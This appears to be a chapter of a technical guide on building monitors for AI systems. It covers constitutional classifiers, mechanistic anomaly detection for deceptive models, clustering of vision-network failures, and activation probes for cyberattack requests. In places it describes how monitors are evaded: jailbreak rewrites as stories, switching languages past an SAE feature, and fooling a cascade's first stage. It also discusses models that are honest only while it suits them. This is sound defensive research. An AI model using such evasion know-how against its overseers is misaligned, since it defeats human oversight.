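Equations can predict a vehicle's braking distance, but not what a user will do with a chat model's answer. Whether a request is acceptable depends on what it means, which is easier to describe in words than in code. At Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues developed a way to turn such descriptions into a monitor (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). They call the written rules a constitution. In their example for chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The harmless categories include listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry.

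The rules become a monitor in four steps:

1. A language model that has not learned to refuse harmful requests writes requests across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another language model removes any refusals that slipped in by accident.
3. The developers multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.
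4. They train two classifiers on the results, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless text. One classifier checks the user's input. The other checks the answer while the chat model is writing it and stops the answer if the predicted harm passes a threshold.

In automated tests with a chemical weapons constitution, the system refused 14% of jailbreak attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. Refusals on real user traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, although the increase in false alarms was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

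Sharma and colleagues found the harmless categories essential for avoiding needless refusals. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) extends this idea in an openly available classifier whose rules name legitimate contexts, such as journalism, victim support and defensive analysis. The developers use these contexts to create harmless examples that share a topic and vocabulary with harmful ones but differ in intent. For cyberattacks, such a pair might be a request to scan one's own network for weaknesses and a request to scan a competitor's.

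This method requires knowledge of chemistry or computer security, but not of the chat model's internals. When a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new examples. They can also use the same examples to train a probe.

The monitor, however, is now a learned model too. Anyone who reads the constitution learns what the classifier should do, but the classifier may have learned something else from the examples. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a check for this problem in a system that sorts Portuguese legal communications. The developers choose the facts of an invented communication, derive its labels using fixed rules, and then generate the text. Afterwards they train a separate classifier on surface features alone, such as text length or the presence of a certain phrase. If that classifier predicts the labels better than chance, the examples contain a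 shortcut. The designer of a cyberattack monitor could run the same check by training a classifier on only the names of hacking tools.

### An explanation as the specification

Each condition so far has referred to something an outsider can check, such as a distance, a series of boxes or the content of a request. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case where such conditions may not be enough. A model predicts what cameras will show, and a planning program chooses the actions with the best-looking predictions. Some of these actions might tamper with the cameras, and the pictures would then look good whatever was happening.

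In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center proposed using the reasons for a model's prediction as the specification. In his example, a model predicts whether a diamond will appear to stay in a vault. The designer collects cases in which the diamond appears to stay there and really does. She then looks for an explanation of how the model arrives at its prediction in those cases, for example by representing a stable object that reflects light into the cameras. When the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe in a new case, the monitor checks whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction. If a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake, the picture is the same but the explanation no longer applies, so the monitor raises an alarm.

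Designers could use a mechanistic anomaly detector without listing the possible tricks in advance. Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, described it in an interview with Daniel Filan (2023) as a way to detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like. Unlike the car's existing monitor, the detector would flag even an ordinary-looking input if the model processed it unusually.

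Christiano hoped this would help detect deception. A model might give honest answers in training only because honesty served some goal of its own, then give false ones once deployed. If a different internal mechanism produced the false answers, the monitor could detect the change the first time it happened.

This requires an explanation of how the model's weights produce nearly all of the normal behaviour, which is very different from a heatmap or a sentence. The explanation must have separable parts, and a program must be able to calculate how far those parts account for any single output. People don't have to be able to read it, and it doesn't have to be a proof. Christiano was looking for a weaker kind of argument that further evidence could overturn. In 2022 he acknowledged that he had not yet adequately defined such an explanation, and that finding one for a real model might be impossible.

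He did outline how a monitor could use one. Suppose that three mechanisms account for 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the trusted cases, and that the designer is sure that bad mechanisms account for less than 1%. The third mechanism could then be bad, because the other two account for 99.5% of the cases, but the second could not, because the first and third account for only 90.5%. The monitor therefore flags any new output that depends on the third mechanism, which is a false alarm if that mechanism is harmless.

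Christiano considered it a more serious problem that the monitor might also raise a false alarm over a clever new defence against a thief. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, such a defence is an abnormal reason for the diamond to appear safe, and the monitor might flag it just as it would a tampered camera. Vaniver, commenting on the post, argued that in the typical important case, people want the AI to act for unusual reasons. Christiano suggested comparing two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A successful defence affects both readings by keeping the diamond in place, whereas a thief has to falsify each reading separately. He had not worked out whether this would work in general. For detecting deception, he thought it might be acceptable to flag every unfamiliar situation and have people examine it.

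Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested simpler versions of the idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained two language models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name like "Alice", and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name like "Bob". The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice-like names. The researchers then tested them on harder questions with new names of both kinds.

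The simplest detectors measured how far the model's activations were from those in the normal cases. Others used SAE features. A third group used attribution to estimate how much parts of the network, rather than parts of the input, affect the answer. This method is closer to what Christiano had in mind because it concerns causes. The table gives average scores for the detectors trained only on normal cases. A score is the probability that a detector ranks a random Bob-like case as more anomalous than a random Alice-like one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover two ways of calculating how anomalous a case is.

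| Signal | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.82–0.85 | 0.74–0.76 |
| Attribution to parts of the network | 0.83–0.85 | 0.64–0.73 |
| SAE features | no result | 0.73–0.74 |

The more elaborate signals were no better overall than plain distance. The results of an SAE detector and a distance detector were almost perfectly correlated across tasks and layers, so both were probably detecting the same differences. Attribution sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations failed completely, but a simple combination of the two did not improve average performance.

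Results also varied greatly between tasks. The detectors for Llama averaged about 0.9 or higher on arithmetic, but about 0.5 on judging the sentiment of a text and on questions about city populations, even though the model had learned the faulty rules for both. Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe inspired by earlier work at Anthropic that used probes to detect models with deliberately implanted bad behaviour. They trained theirs to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, and it averaged only 0.64 on Mistral.

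They concluded that such detectors might be useful where little is at stake, but none worked on every model and task. None of the detectors contained the kind of explanation Christiano described, so this result doesn't refute his proposal. But it does mean a designer who wants to use the idea today has little reason to start with anything more complicated than distance between activations.

### When the designer has to look inside

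A designer can specify the condition a monitor checks without examining the model's internals if something she can observe distinguishes good behaviour from bad early enough to act. Examples are a car approaching a wall and a chat model explaining how to purify a restricted chemical. Explanations of the model may still help her choose a signal in such cases, but she does not need them to define bad behaviour.

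Hidden intent is different, because a model that is always honest and one that is honest only while it suits some other goal may give identical answers for months. The designer can easily write the rule that a model must not deceive its users, but she cannot label examples of the second model's behaviour by reading its answers, so she has nothing to train a classifier on. Johnston and colleagues had labels only because they had built the faulty behaviour into the models. Without labels, the designer needs some account of what normally happens inside the model, and no method yet provides a reliable one.

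The designer may be able to avoid the problem by limiting what the model can do. A speed limit in front of a wall works regardless of why the controller accelerates, and so does a rule that a program may not delete files without a person's approval. This is harder when the output itself is dangerous and nobody can check it in time, as with subtly wrong advice on a question users cannot answer themselves.

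If an administrator and an intruder have identical conversations with the chat model, it computes the same activations for both, so no explanation of the model can reveal the intruder's hidden intent. The designer then needs either outside information, such as who owns the network, or a rule that applies to the request no matter who sends it.

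## Finding the conditions under which the model fails

A specification defines bad behaviour but does not show when to expect it, so engineers also use a failure model. Suppose a car's wheel sensor sticks at 30 km/h. The braking software then receives the wrong speed, underestimates the distance it needs and brakes too late. An engineer who knows this chain can put a check at any point along it, for example by comparing the wheel sensor's speed reading with the one from satellite navigation.

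A neural network is hard to divide into parts in the way Heyn and colleagues describe, because its neurons do not have separate functions as a sensor and a braking program do. When a pedestrian detector misses someone, every neuron is still working as trained, and the error comes from the combined effect of millions of parameters.

The car industry has a standard for hazards of this kind, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards caused by an incomplete specification or inadequate performance, even if nothing has malfunctioned. One of its central terms is "triggering condition", which ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes as a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a reaction in the system and may lead to a hazardous event. For example, low sun could be a triggering condition for a pedestrian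 detector.

A list of triggering conditions isn't a full failure model because it omits the mechanism, but a monitor can use the list if the car can measure the conditions. The standard gives limited help with finding these conditions. Tambon and colleagues noted that the 2019 version had no strict criteria for problems specific to learned models, such as inputs unlike the training data.

### Grouping failures by heatmap

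Engineers can look for triggering conditions by collecting the images that a network gets wrong and checking what they have in common. This is slow with thousands of images, and an engineer may overlook a rare cause. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a method that partly automates the work. The researchers developed it with IEE, which makes sensors for car interiors.

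HUDD uses a form of attribution that starts at the network's output and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the neurons that contributed to it. The result is a heatmap of the neurons inside the network as well as one of the image. If two images go wrong for the same reason, the same neurons should matter in both. The method has five steps:

1. Run the network on labelled test images and keep the ones it gets wrong.
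2. For each of these images, calculate how much every neuron in a layer contributed to the answer.
3. Compare the results for every pair of images and merge similar images into clusters.
4. Do this for every layer and keep the clusters from the layer where they are tightest.
5. Have an engineer look at a few images from each cluster and name what they share.

One of the test networks used pictures of a driver's eye to decide in which of eight directions the driver was looking. In some clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the border between two directions. In one cluster the eye was looking straight ahead, which was not among the eight directions, so none of the available answers was correct. HUDD had exposed a gap in the specification, and the remedy was to add a ninth direction.

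Fahmy and colleagues applied HUDD to six networks, one each for recognising gaze direction, closed eyes, head position, eyeglasses, traffic signs and facial landmarks such as the corners of the mouth. HUDD produced 14 to 20 clusters for each network except the landmark detector, which had 71 because the researchers analysed each part of the face separately. An engineer who looked at five images per cluster would see 1.5% to 23% of the failures instead of all of them.

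To check that the clusters were meaningful, the researchers used simulated images, for which they knew settings such as the angle of the head. A cluster passed if at least one setting varied no more than half as much within it as among all the failures. All the gaze and head position clusters passed, as did 96% of the landmark clusters and 57% of the closed-eye clusters. The test is lenient, since one of several dozen settings may vary less in a small cluster by chance.

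A stricter test checked whether the clusters matched values that the researchers expected to cause errors, such as a gaze angle on the border between two directions. About 87% of the gaze clusters, 88% of the head position clusters and 57% of the closed-eye clusters did. Two of the remaining head position clusters contained faces with visible white teeth, which did not appear in the training images and may have caused the errors. The researchers had not listed teeth as a possible cause, so HUDD can reveal unexpected causes, but only if they have already produced failures.

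### From a cluster to a rule

A cluster is still only a group of pictures. An engineer may notice that all the drivers have turned their heads but not how far they have turned them, or that the light also matters. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events*, therefore developed SEDE, which describes each cluster by a rule about simulator settings. It works on real photographs, for which nobody has recorded such settings:

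1. HUDD groups the photographs that the network gets wrong.
2. For each cluster, a search program varies the simulator's settings until it has a diverse set of artificial images whose heatmaps place them in the cluster.
3. Two more searches find similar images that the network gets wrong and, for each of these, a close neighbour that it gets right.
4. A rule-learning program compares the settings of the wrong and right images and finds the ranges that separate them.

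Comparing failures with very similar inputs on which the network succeeds makes the rule precise. If the network fails on an image with the head at 52 degrees and succeeds on an otherwise similar image at 49, the boundary probably lies between those angles.

In one example, the rules predict an error if the head turns sideways by more than 50.34 degrees and a correct answer if it turns by less than 13.34. Between those angles, they predict an error only if the head also tilts by more than 60 degrees.

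The researchers tested SEDE on two head position networks trained with different simulators and on a facial landmark network. HUDD had found 31 clusters, and SEDE produced rules for 26. For four of the other five, the search found no artificial images that belonged to the cluster. For the fifth, it found none that the network got wrong, possibly because the errors came from jewellery, which the simulator could not draw. For each of the 26 clusters, the researchers generated 500 new images that matched the rule and measured the network's accuracy on them.

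| Network | Accuracy on random simulated images | Accuracy on images that match a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Head position, simpler simulator | 87.0% | 6.2% to 79.8% |
| Head position, more realistic simulator | 85.2% | 34.0% to 66.6% |
| Facial landmarks | 43.2% | 2.0% to 39.2% |

For 25 of the 26 rules, accuracy was significantly lower on matching images than on random ones, but some rules would be much more useful to a monitor designer than others. If a monitor raised an alarm whenever an image matched the best rule for the first network, about 94% of its alarms would be correct. With the worst rule, four out of five would be false.

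These figures come from simulated images, so they do not show how well the rules predict failures in real cars. Some indirect evidence suggests that the rules carry over. When Fahmy and colleagues retrained the networks on images generated from the rules, accuracy on real photographs rose by between 4.5 and 18.7 percentage points. Retraining on the same number of random simulated images made two of the three networks worse. However, the real photographs used to test the head position networks all showed the same person.

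### From a rule to a monitor condition

Fahmy and colleagues used the rules to retrain the model and proposed using them to estimate how often drivers would encounter a dangerous condition. A rule might be, for example, that a head position network fails when the driver turns her head by more than 50 degrees. Turning such a rule into a monitor takes some further work.

The simulator sets the head angle, but the car has to measure it and cannot rely on the head position network, whose output is in doubt. A separate depth sensor might work. The real photographs in the SEDE experiments came with head angles recorded by a Kinect, a motion sensor made for a games console. If the car's depth sensor can be wrong by 5 degrees, the monitor should raise the alarm at 45 degrees. The system could then treat the head position as unknown instead of assuming that the driver is watching the road.

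The designer also has to find out what share of the network's errors the condition catches. In an invented example, the camera takes 10,000 images, and the driver's head is beyond the limit in 400 of them. The network gets 240 of these wrong, along with 192 of the other 9,600. A monitor that flags all 400 images has a recall of 56% and a false positive rate of 1.7%. The 192 errors it misses have other causes, so the designer needs more rules or a different kind of signal to catch them.

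The same approach could help the braking car, whose existing monitor cannot catch pedestrians that the detector misses. Suppose tests show that the detector often misses people more than 50 metres away in low sun. The radar measures the distance, and the car can work out the sun's position from the time, its location and its heading. The monitor could therefore recognise the dangerous condition even when the detector reports nothing, and slow the car or alert the driver.

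Other conditions are much harder to measure. To act on the discovery about white teeth, the car would need another vision system to look for teeth, and that system could make mistakes too. It would make more sense to add smiling faces to the training data.

### Grouping failures without explanations

HUDD needs access to the network's internals, but a designer can also group failures by what the images look like. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2023) compares the two approaches. The researchers came from the group that developed HUDD and had also developed a rival method that uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes for an image, and similar images have similar lists. The embeddings came from general-purpose networks trained on everyday photographs, so they contained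 no information about how the car's network reached its answer.

The researchers tested 99 combinations of image features and clustering methods on six networks for cars. To know the true causes of failure, they altered images that the networks got right until the networks failed. For example, they added masks, sunglasses or a hand in front of the face, or made the images dark, blurred or noisy. They measured purity, the share of a cluster's images that have the same cause, and coverage, the share of causes that make up at least 90% of some cluster.

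Embeddings did better overall than heatmaps. Combinations that used embeddings without further training had a median purity of 80%, compared with 65% for heatmap methods and another alternative grouped together. The researchers' recommended combination averaged 94.3% purity and 96.7% coverage. They think heatmaps did worse because they show which parts of an image affected the answer, whereas darkness or blur affects the whole image. Two blurred faces with shadows in different places may produce different heatmaps and end up in different clusters.

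The altered images may have favoured embeddings because most of the changes were easy to see. For three of the networks, the researchers also examined failures on unaltered images. A version of HUDD had the highest purity on these, at 92%, compared with 87% for the recommended embedding method. But it covered only 91% of the known causes, whereas the embedding method covered them all. Attaoui and colleagues prefer the embedding method for safety work, and the same reasoning applies to monitors, because a monitor will not check for causes that its designer overlooked.

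Both approaches still require human work. In the experiment with altered images, the recommended method produced 174 clusters for 28 causes, so an engineer would see each cause about six times. No method did well with causes that accounted for less than 5% of the failures.

An even simpler method is to sort the failures by metadata, such as the time of day, the weather or the car's speed. If the test images come from a simulator, the settings are already recorded, and Fahmy and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary rule learner can then find the common factors without SEDE's searches. Metadata is useful to a monitor designer because the car can measure much of it, so a rule about speed or time of day can go straight into a monitor. With a cluster of images, somebody first has to work out what the images share and then find a way to measure it. However, metadata can reveal only causes that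 somebody thought to record, so it would have missed the drivers' teeth.

It therefore makes sense to sort the failures by metadata first, then group the unexplained ones by embedding, and use heatmaps if those clusters make no sense. The designer of a cyberattack probe could similarly sort the attacks it missed by language, length and the tools they mention, then group those still unexplained by the similarity of their text.

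### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

All these methods start from known failures, but a model can have a serious defect that has not yet caused any. Suppose a hospital puts its tag only on X-rays of young children, and a network learns to estimate age from the tag. As long as the test images come from the same hospital, the network gets them right, so there are no failures to group. The defect becomes visible only when another hospital uses the network.

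In principle, an explanation could reveal such a shortcut in advance. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), using networks that estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. They trained some networks on images in which a misleading cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) always accompanied one of the possible answers. They counted a network as flawed if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to the associated one more than 85% of the time, and as sound if no cue did so more than 10% of the time.

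The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. The first was heatmaps, which they produced with four methods. The second, TCAV, measures how strongly an answer depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. The third finds the training images that most influenced an answer.

Heatmaps could confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. For bone age, the researchers compared the flawed network's heatmaps of tagged X-rays with an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the heatmaps from the four methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81. But the sound network's heatmaps also scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so they often highlighted the tag even though that network did not rely on it. An engineer could easily mistake this highlighting for evidence of a defect. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

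The researchers simulated an engineer who suspects nothing by comparing the two networks' heatmaps of X-rays without a tag. For three of the four methods, the similarity score was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' own standard, so the flaw did change the heatmaps somewhat. But an engineer usually has no sound network for comparison, and a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. TCAV had a similar limitation. It detected the tag when the researchers tested for it, but its scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not distinguish the flawed network from the sound one.

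Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds for use. Some participants received a warning about possible misleading cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, warning |
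|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants who saw explanations doubted the flawed network somewhat more than those who saw none, but they did not reject it. When participants were warned, only those who used TCAV rejected the network.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this negative conclusion. It proposes a different way to measure how well explanations reveal unknown cues and argues that some explanations may be effective. *AuditBench* gives the negative conclusion some support, because in its tests of language models the best tools for discovering hidden behaviours did not look inside the model.

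A designer who does not know what to look for should therefore first look for data where a shortcut would stop working, such as X-rays from other hospitals or attacks written by people who did not help create the training set. The failures can suggest a cause, which she can then test directly. Adebayo and colleagues established which networks were flawed by adding the cue and counting how often the answer changed, which required no explanation. The designer of the cyberattack probe could likewise add the names of hacking tools to harmless requests and count how many the probe then flags.

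She will still miss some conditions. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs, like the one in the braking car, can catch some of these because it does not depend on a list. But it would not react to the hospital tag, which is familiar from the training data.

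## Choosing what to watch inside a language model

The designer of a cyberattack monitor can monitor the activations that the chat model already computes. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In a medium-sized model, the list may be about 4,000 numbers long, and none of the numbers is labeled with what it represents.

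The designer can get a trigger feature from these numbers in two ways. She can train a probe on labelled examples without knowing what any of the numbers means, or she can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and pick a feature whose label matches what she wants to catch. Only the second method depends on an explanation of the model. Several groups have compared the two methods on the same data, so this is one of the few design steps where the value of an explanation has been measured.

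### Training a probe

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in a token's activation *x* by a weight, adds up the results, adds a constant *b*, and averages over the *n* tokens of the request:

score = (1/*n*) Σ (*w* · *x* + *b*)

Suppose each activation has only three numbers, and training has produced the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and the constant −1. In a three-token request, a token with the activation (1, 0, 2) scores 2×1 − 1×0 + 0.5×2 − 1 = 2. The other two tokens have the activations (0, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 2) and score −2 and 3, so the average is 1. A standard formula turns this average into a probability of 0.73, and the monitor raises an alarm if the probability exceeds its threshold.

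Training adjusts the weights until the harmful examples get probabilities near 1 and the harmless ones get probabilities near 0.

### Picking a feature with a name

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation *a* into a much longer list of feature values *z*, most of which are zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activation from that list. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, give typical sizes of about 4,096 numbers in the activation and 16,384 features, of which about 100 are active at a time. Training tries to minimise

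‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *â* is the rebuilt activation. The first term adds up the squared errors. The second adds up the feature values, and λ determines how heavily they count. If the activation (1, 0, 2) comes back as (0.9, 0.1, 1.8), the first term is 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.06. If two features are active, with values of 1.5 and 0.5, and λ is 0.1, the second term is 0.2 and the total is 0.26. Extra features might make the rebuilt activation more accurate but would increase the second term, so the SAE learns to describe each activation with few features. Nothing in the formula rewards features that people can understand. Researchers hope that readable features will emerge because a few meaningful parts are an efficient way to describe an activation.

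The labels come later, usually from another language model. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025) describes the standard procedure. The labelling model reads passages on which a feature is strongly active, weakly active or inactive, and writes a label describing what sort of text activates the feature. To test the label, researchers give the model new passages and ask it to estimate how active the feature will be on each. They score the label by how closely the ranking of these estimates matches the true ranking.

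Some feature labels are wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that picked out items related to Italy almost perfectly but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". A designer who searched the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

The simplest monitor of this kind raises an alarm when one feature exceeds a threshold. Most researchers instead choose the features whose average values differ most between the positive and negative examples, then train a small linear probe on those features' values. This hybrid, usually called an SAE probe, therefore needs labelled examples, as an ordinary probe does.

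### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on about 3,200 examples to detect when someone asks Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, for help with a cyberattack. Nearly all the examples were short, but Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide a request among several code repositories. Training on long inputs worked well, but the activations no longer fitted in memory and training cost 22 times as much. They therefore looked for a probe that could learn from short requests and still work on long ones.

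The linear probe missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones, because averaging over a long text dilutes the score of a short harmful passage. In the example above, the three tokens had an average score of 1. If the same three tokens appear among 997 ordinary ones that each score −2, the average falls to −1.99 and the monitor does not raise an alarm. Kramár and colleagues also tried an attention probe, which learns to weight some tokens more than others, but it still missed 88% of the long attacks.

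Their remedy, MultiMax, replaces the average with a maximum:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (*v*ₕ · *y*ⱼ)

Here *y*ⱼ is the activation of token *j* after a small neural network has transformed it, and each *v*ₕ is a separate set of learned weights. For each set, the probe keeps only the highest token score, then adds up these maximums. If a single set of weights gave the token scores in the example, the result would be 3, no matter how many ordinary tokens surrounded the attack.

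MultiMax missed only 0.4% of the long attacks, but it also raised false alarms on nearly 8% of long harmless inputs. A likely reason is that a million tokens provide many chances for one stray high score. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests a probe that calculates a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. With plain averages and windows of three, the attack in the example would still score 1, while a single stray token scoring 3 among ordinary tokens scoring −2 would produce only (−2 + 3 − 2)/3 = −0.33.

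| Monitor | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms, ordinary short requests | False alarms, long harmless requests | False alarms, harmless security questions | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% | 4.7% | 5.35% |
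| Selected probe, highest window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 2.04% |

The weighted error also covers other kinds of attack and conversations with several turns. It counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because real attacks are very rare. MultiMax therefore does worse overall than the attention probe, even though it catches nearly all the long attacks. A designer who worried less about false alarms would rank the probes differently.

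The comparison is probably unfair to linear probes. Kramár and colleagues tuned their training for larger probes, and their linear probe did much worse on public datasets than an ordinary linear classifier from earlier work. Better training might have reduced its errors on short requests, but averaging would still have diluted a short attack.

The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 probe designs. Given only an attention probe to start from and a score to improve, it arrived at designs similar to MultiMax without any account of how Gemini represents an attack.

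The selected probe costs over 10,000 times less to run than a language-model monitor. The cascade treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above an upper one, and sends everything in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of cases sent to Flash (about 3% according to an appendix, for the same setting), the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. A weaker monitor can improve a stronger one in this way if the two make different mistakes.

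None of this significantly reduced the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote short attacks as part of a story. The selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, and Flash missed 21%. So although Google has used the findings in its deployed monitors, a designer should not expect such a probe alone to stop a persistent attacker.

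### Other probes that reuse the model's work

A year earlier, Anthropic researchers had tried to make their constitutional classifiers cheaper. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests to the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25% to the running cost. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained replacements on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons.

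To handle long inputs, the probe keeps a running score. At each token, it averages the token's own score with the previous running score, and it reports the highest running score reached. This probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the chat model and needed almost no extra computation. Retraining a copy of the chat model's last layer worked better, performing about as well as a classifier a quarter of the chat model's size.

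Both also worked well as the first stage of a cascade, cutting the compute needed more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. If the probe uses 0.1% as much compute as the chat model and passes 5% of harmless requests to a monitor as large as the chat model itself, the total is 0.1% + 5% × 100% = 5.1%. But Cunningham and colleagues did not test their monitors against attackers who knew about them. They warn that an attacker who can make the first stage classify a request as harmless with high confidence avoids the second stage.

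The running score did not work well on Gemini. Kramár and colleagues tested a linear probe with this kind of score, and it missed under 2% of long attacks but raised false alarms on 14% of long harmless inputs and 75% of harmless conversations about security. The two groups used different models, topics and training data, so their results do not show that one method is better in general. A designer would have to test both on her own traffic.

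*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes probes for a broader condition, namely conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, but its first attempts relied too heavily on certain words. The researchers therefore changed how they generated the examples and removed those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort by words such as "minor" or "trivial". They then tested probes for Llama 3.3 70B on six other datasets, including medical records and conversations with chat assistants.

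At a false positive rate of 1%, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe had a recall of 43%, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor, but it used about a millionth of the compute. They conclude that neither is accurate enough to be used alone where a false alarm would affect a user directly, but that a probe could be a useful first stage. Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used noticeably improved it, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model.

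The three best probes for this condition all averaged information from every token, either equally or with weights. This probably worked well because the stakes of a conversation depend on its whole context. By contrast, a cyberattack request may occupy one line of a million-token input. The designer therefore needs to know how the evidence is spread through the text before deciding how to combine information from the tokens.

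### Comparing probes with SAE features

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had invested heavily in SAEs and wanted to test whether they helped with a practical task. They chose to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, and focused on how well each method worked on new data. The test set used different jailbreaks from those in the training set, and different sources of harmful and harmless requests.

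The researchers expected SAE features to do better on the new data. A linear probe can use thousands of numbers, so it has many opportunities to learn an accidental pattern. A probe that uses a handful of meaningful features should have fewer.

The opposite happened. The linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the new data. AUC is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. No single SAE feature could separate even the training examples well. Probes that combined about 20 features could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

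Part of the reason may be the information about harmful intent that the SAE loses when it rebuilds the activations. On new data, linear probes trained on the rebuilt activations had an AUC 0.04 to 0.05 lower than probes trained on the original ones. It is also possible that "harmful intent" is not a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE might not supply a good trigger feature.

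These results come from one task, but Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on 113 datasets, including tasks such as recognising front-page headlines and judging grammar. They asked whether a practitioner who already had five ordinary methods would benefit from adding SAE probes. For each dataset, the practitioner would pick the method that did best on a validation set, then measure it on separate test data. This prevents SAE probes from appearing better merely because the researchers tried many and reported the one that scored highest by chance.

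Adding SAE probes slightly lowered average performance under normal conditions, and brought no average benefit when there were very few training examples or when one class was much rarer than the other. A single SAE probe did no better than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test data differed from the training data.

A sensible label for a feature can still mislead. A feature for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it was not active on the French phrase at all. Most people would have checked the label in English, where it was correct. If a security monitor relied on a "malware" feature with the same flaw, a user could evade it by switching languages.

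How well SAE probes appear to perform also depends on what they are compared with. When each method used only the last token, SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token, by taking each feature's highest value, but fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token, through attention. Much of the apparent advantage of SAEs had come from using more of the text.

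This helps explain a more favourable result from OpenAI. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested GPT-4o on detecting harassment, violence and false answers, and on classifying film reviews. With enough training data, SAE probes that used every token generally did better than ordinary probes that used only the last token. They recommend SAE probes when a monitor has little computing power to spare. But they did not compare SAE probes with attention probes, and SAE probes trained on English did relatively poorly in other languages.

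Tillman and Mossing also found a simpler way to improve a probe. They appended a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and read the activation at the end. This worked especially well with few training examples and usually carried over to new data. The method requires some extra computation for each request, but no explanation of the model's features.

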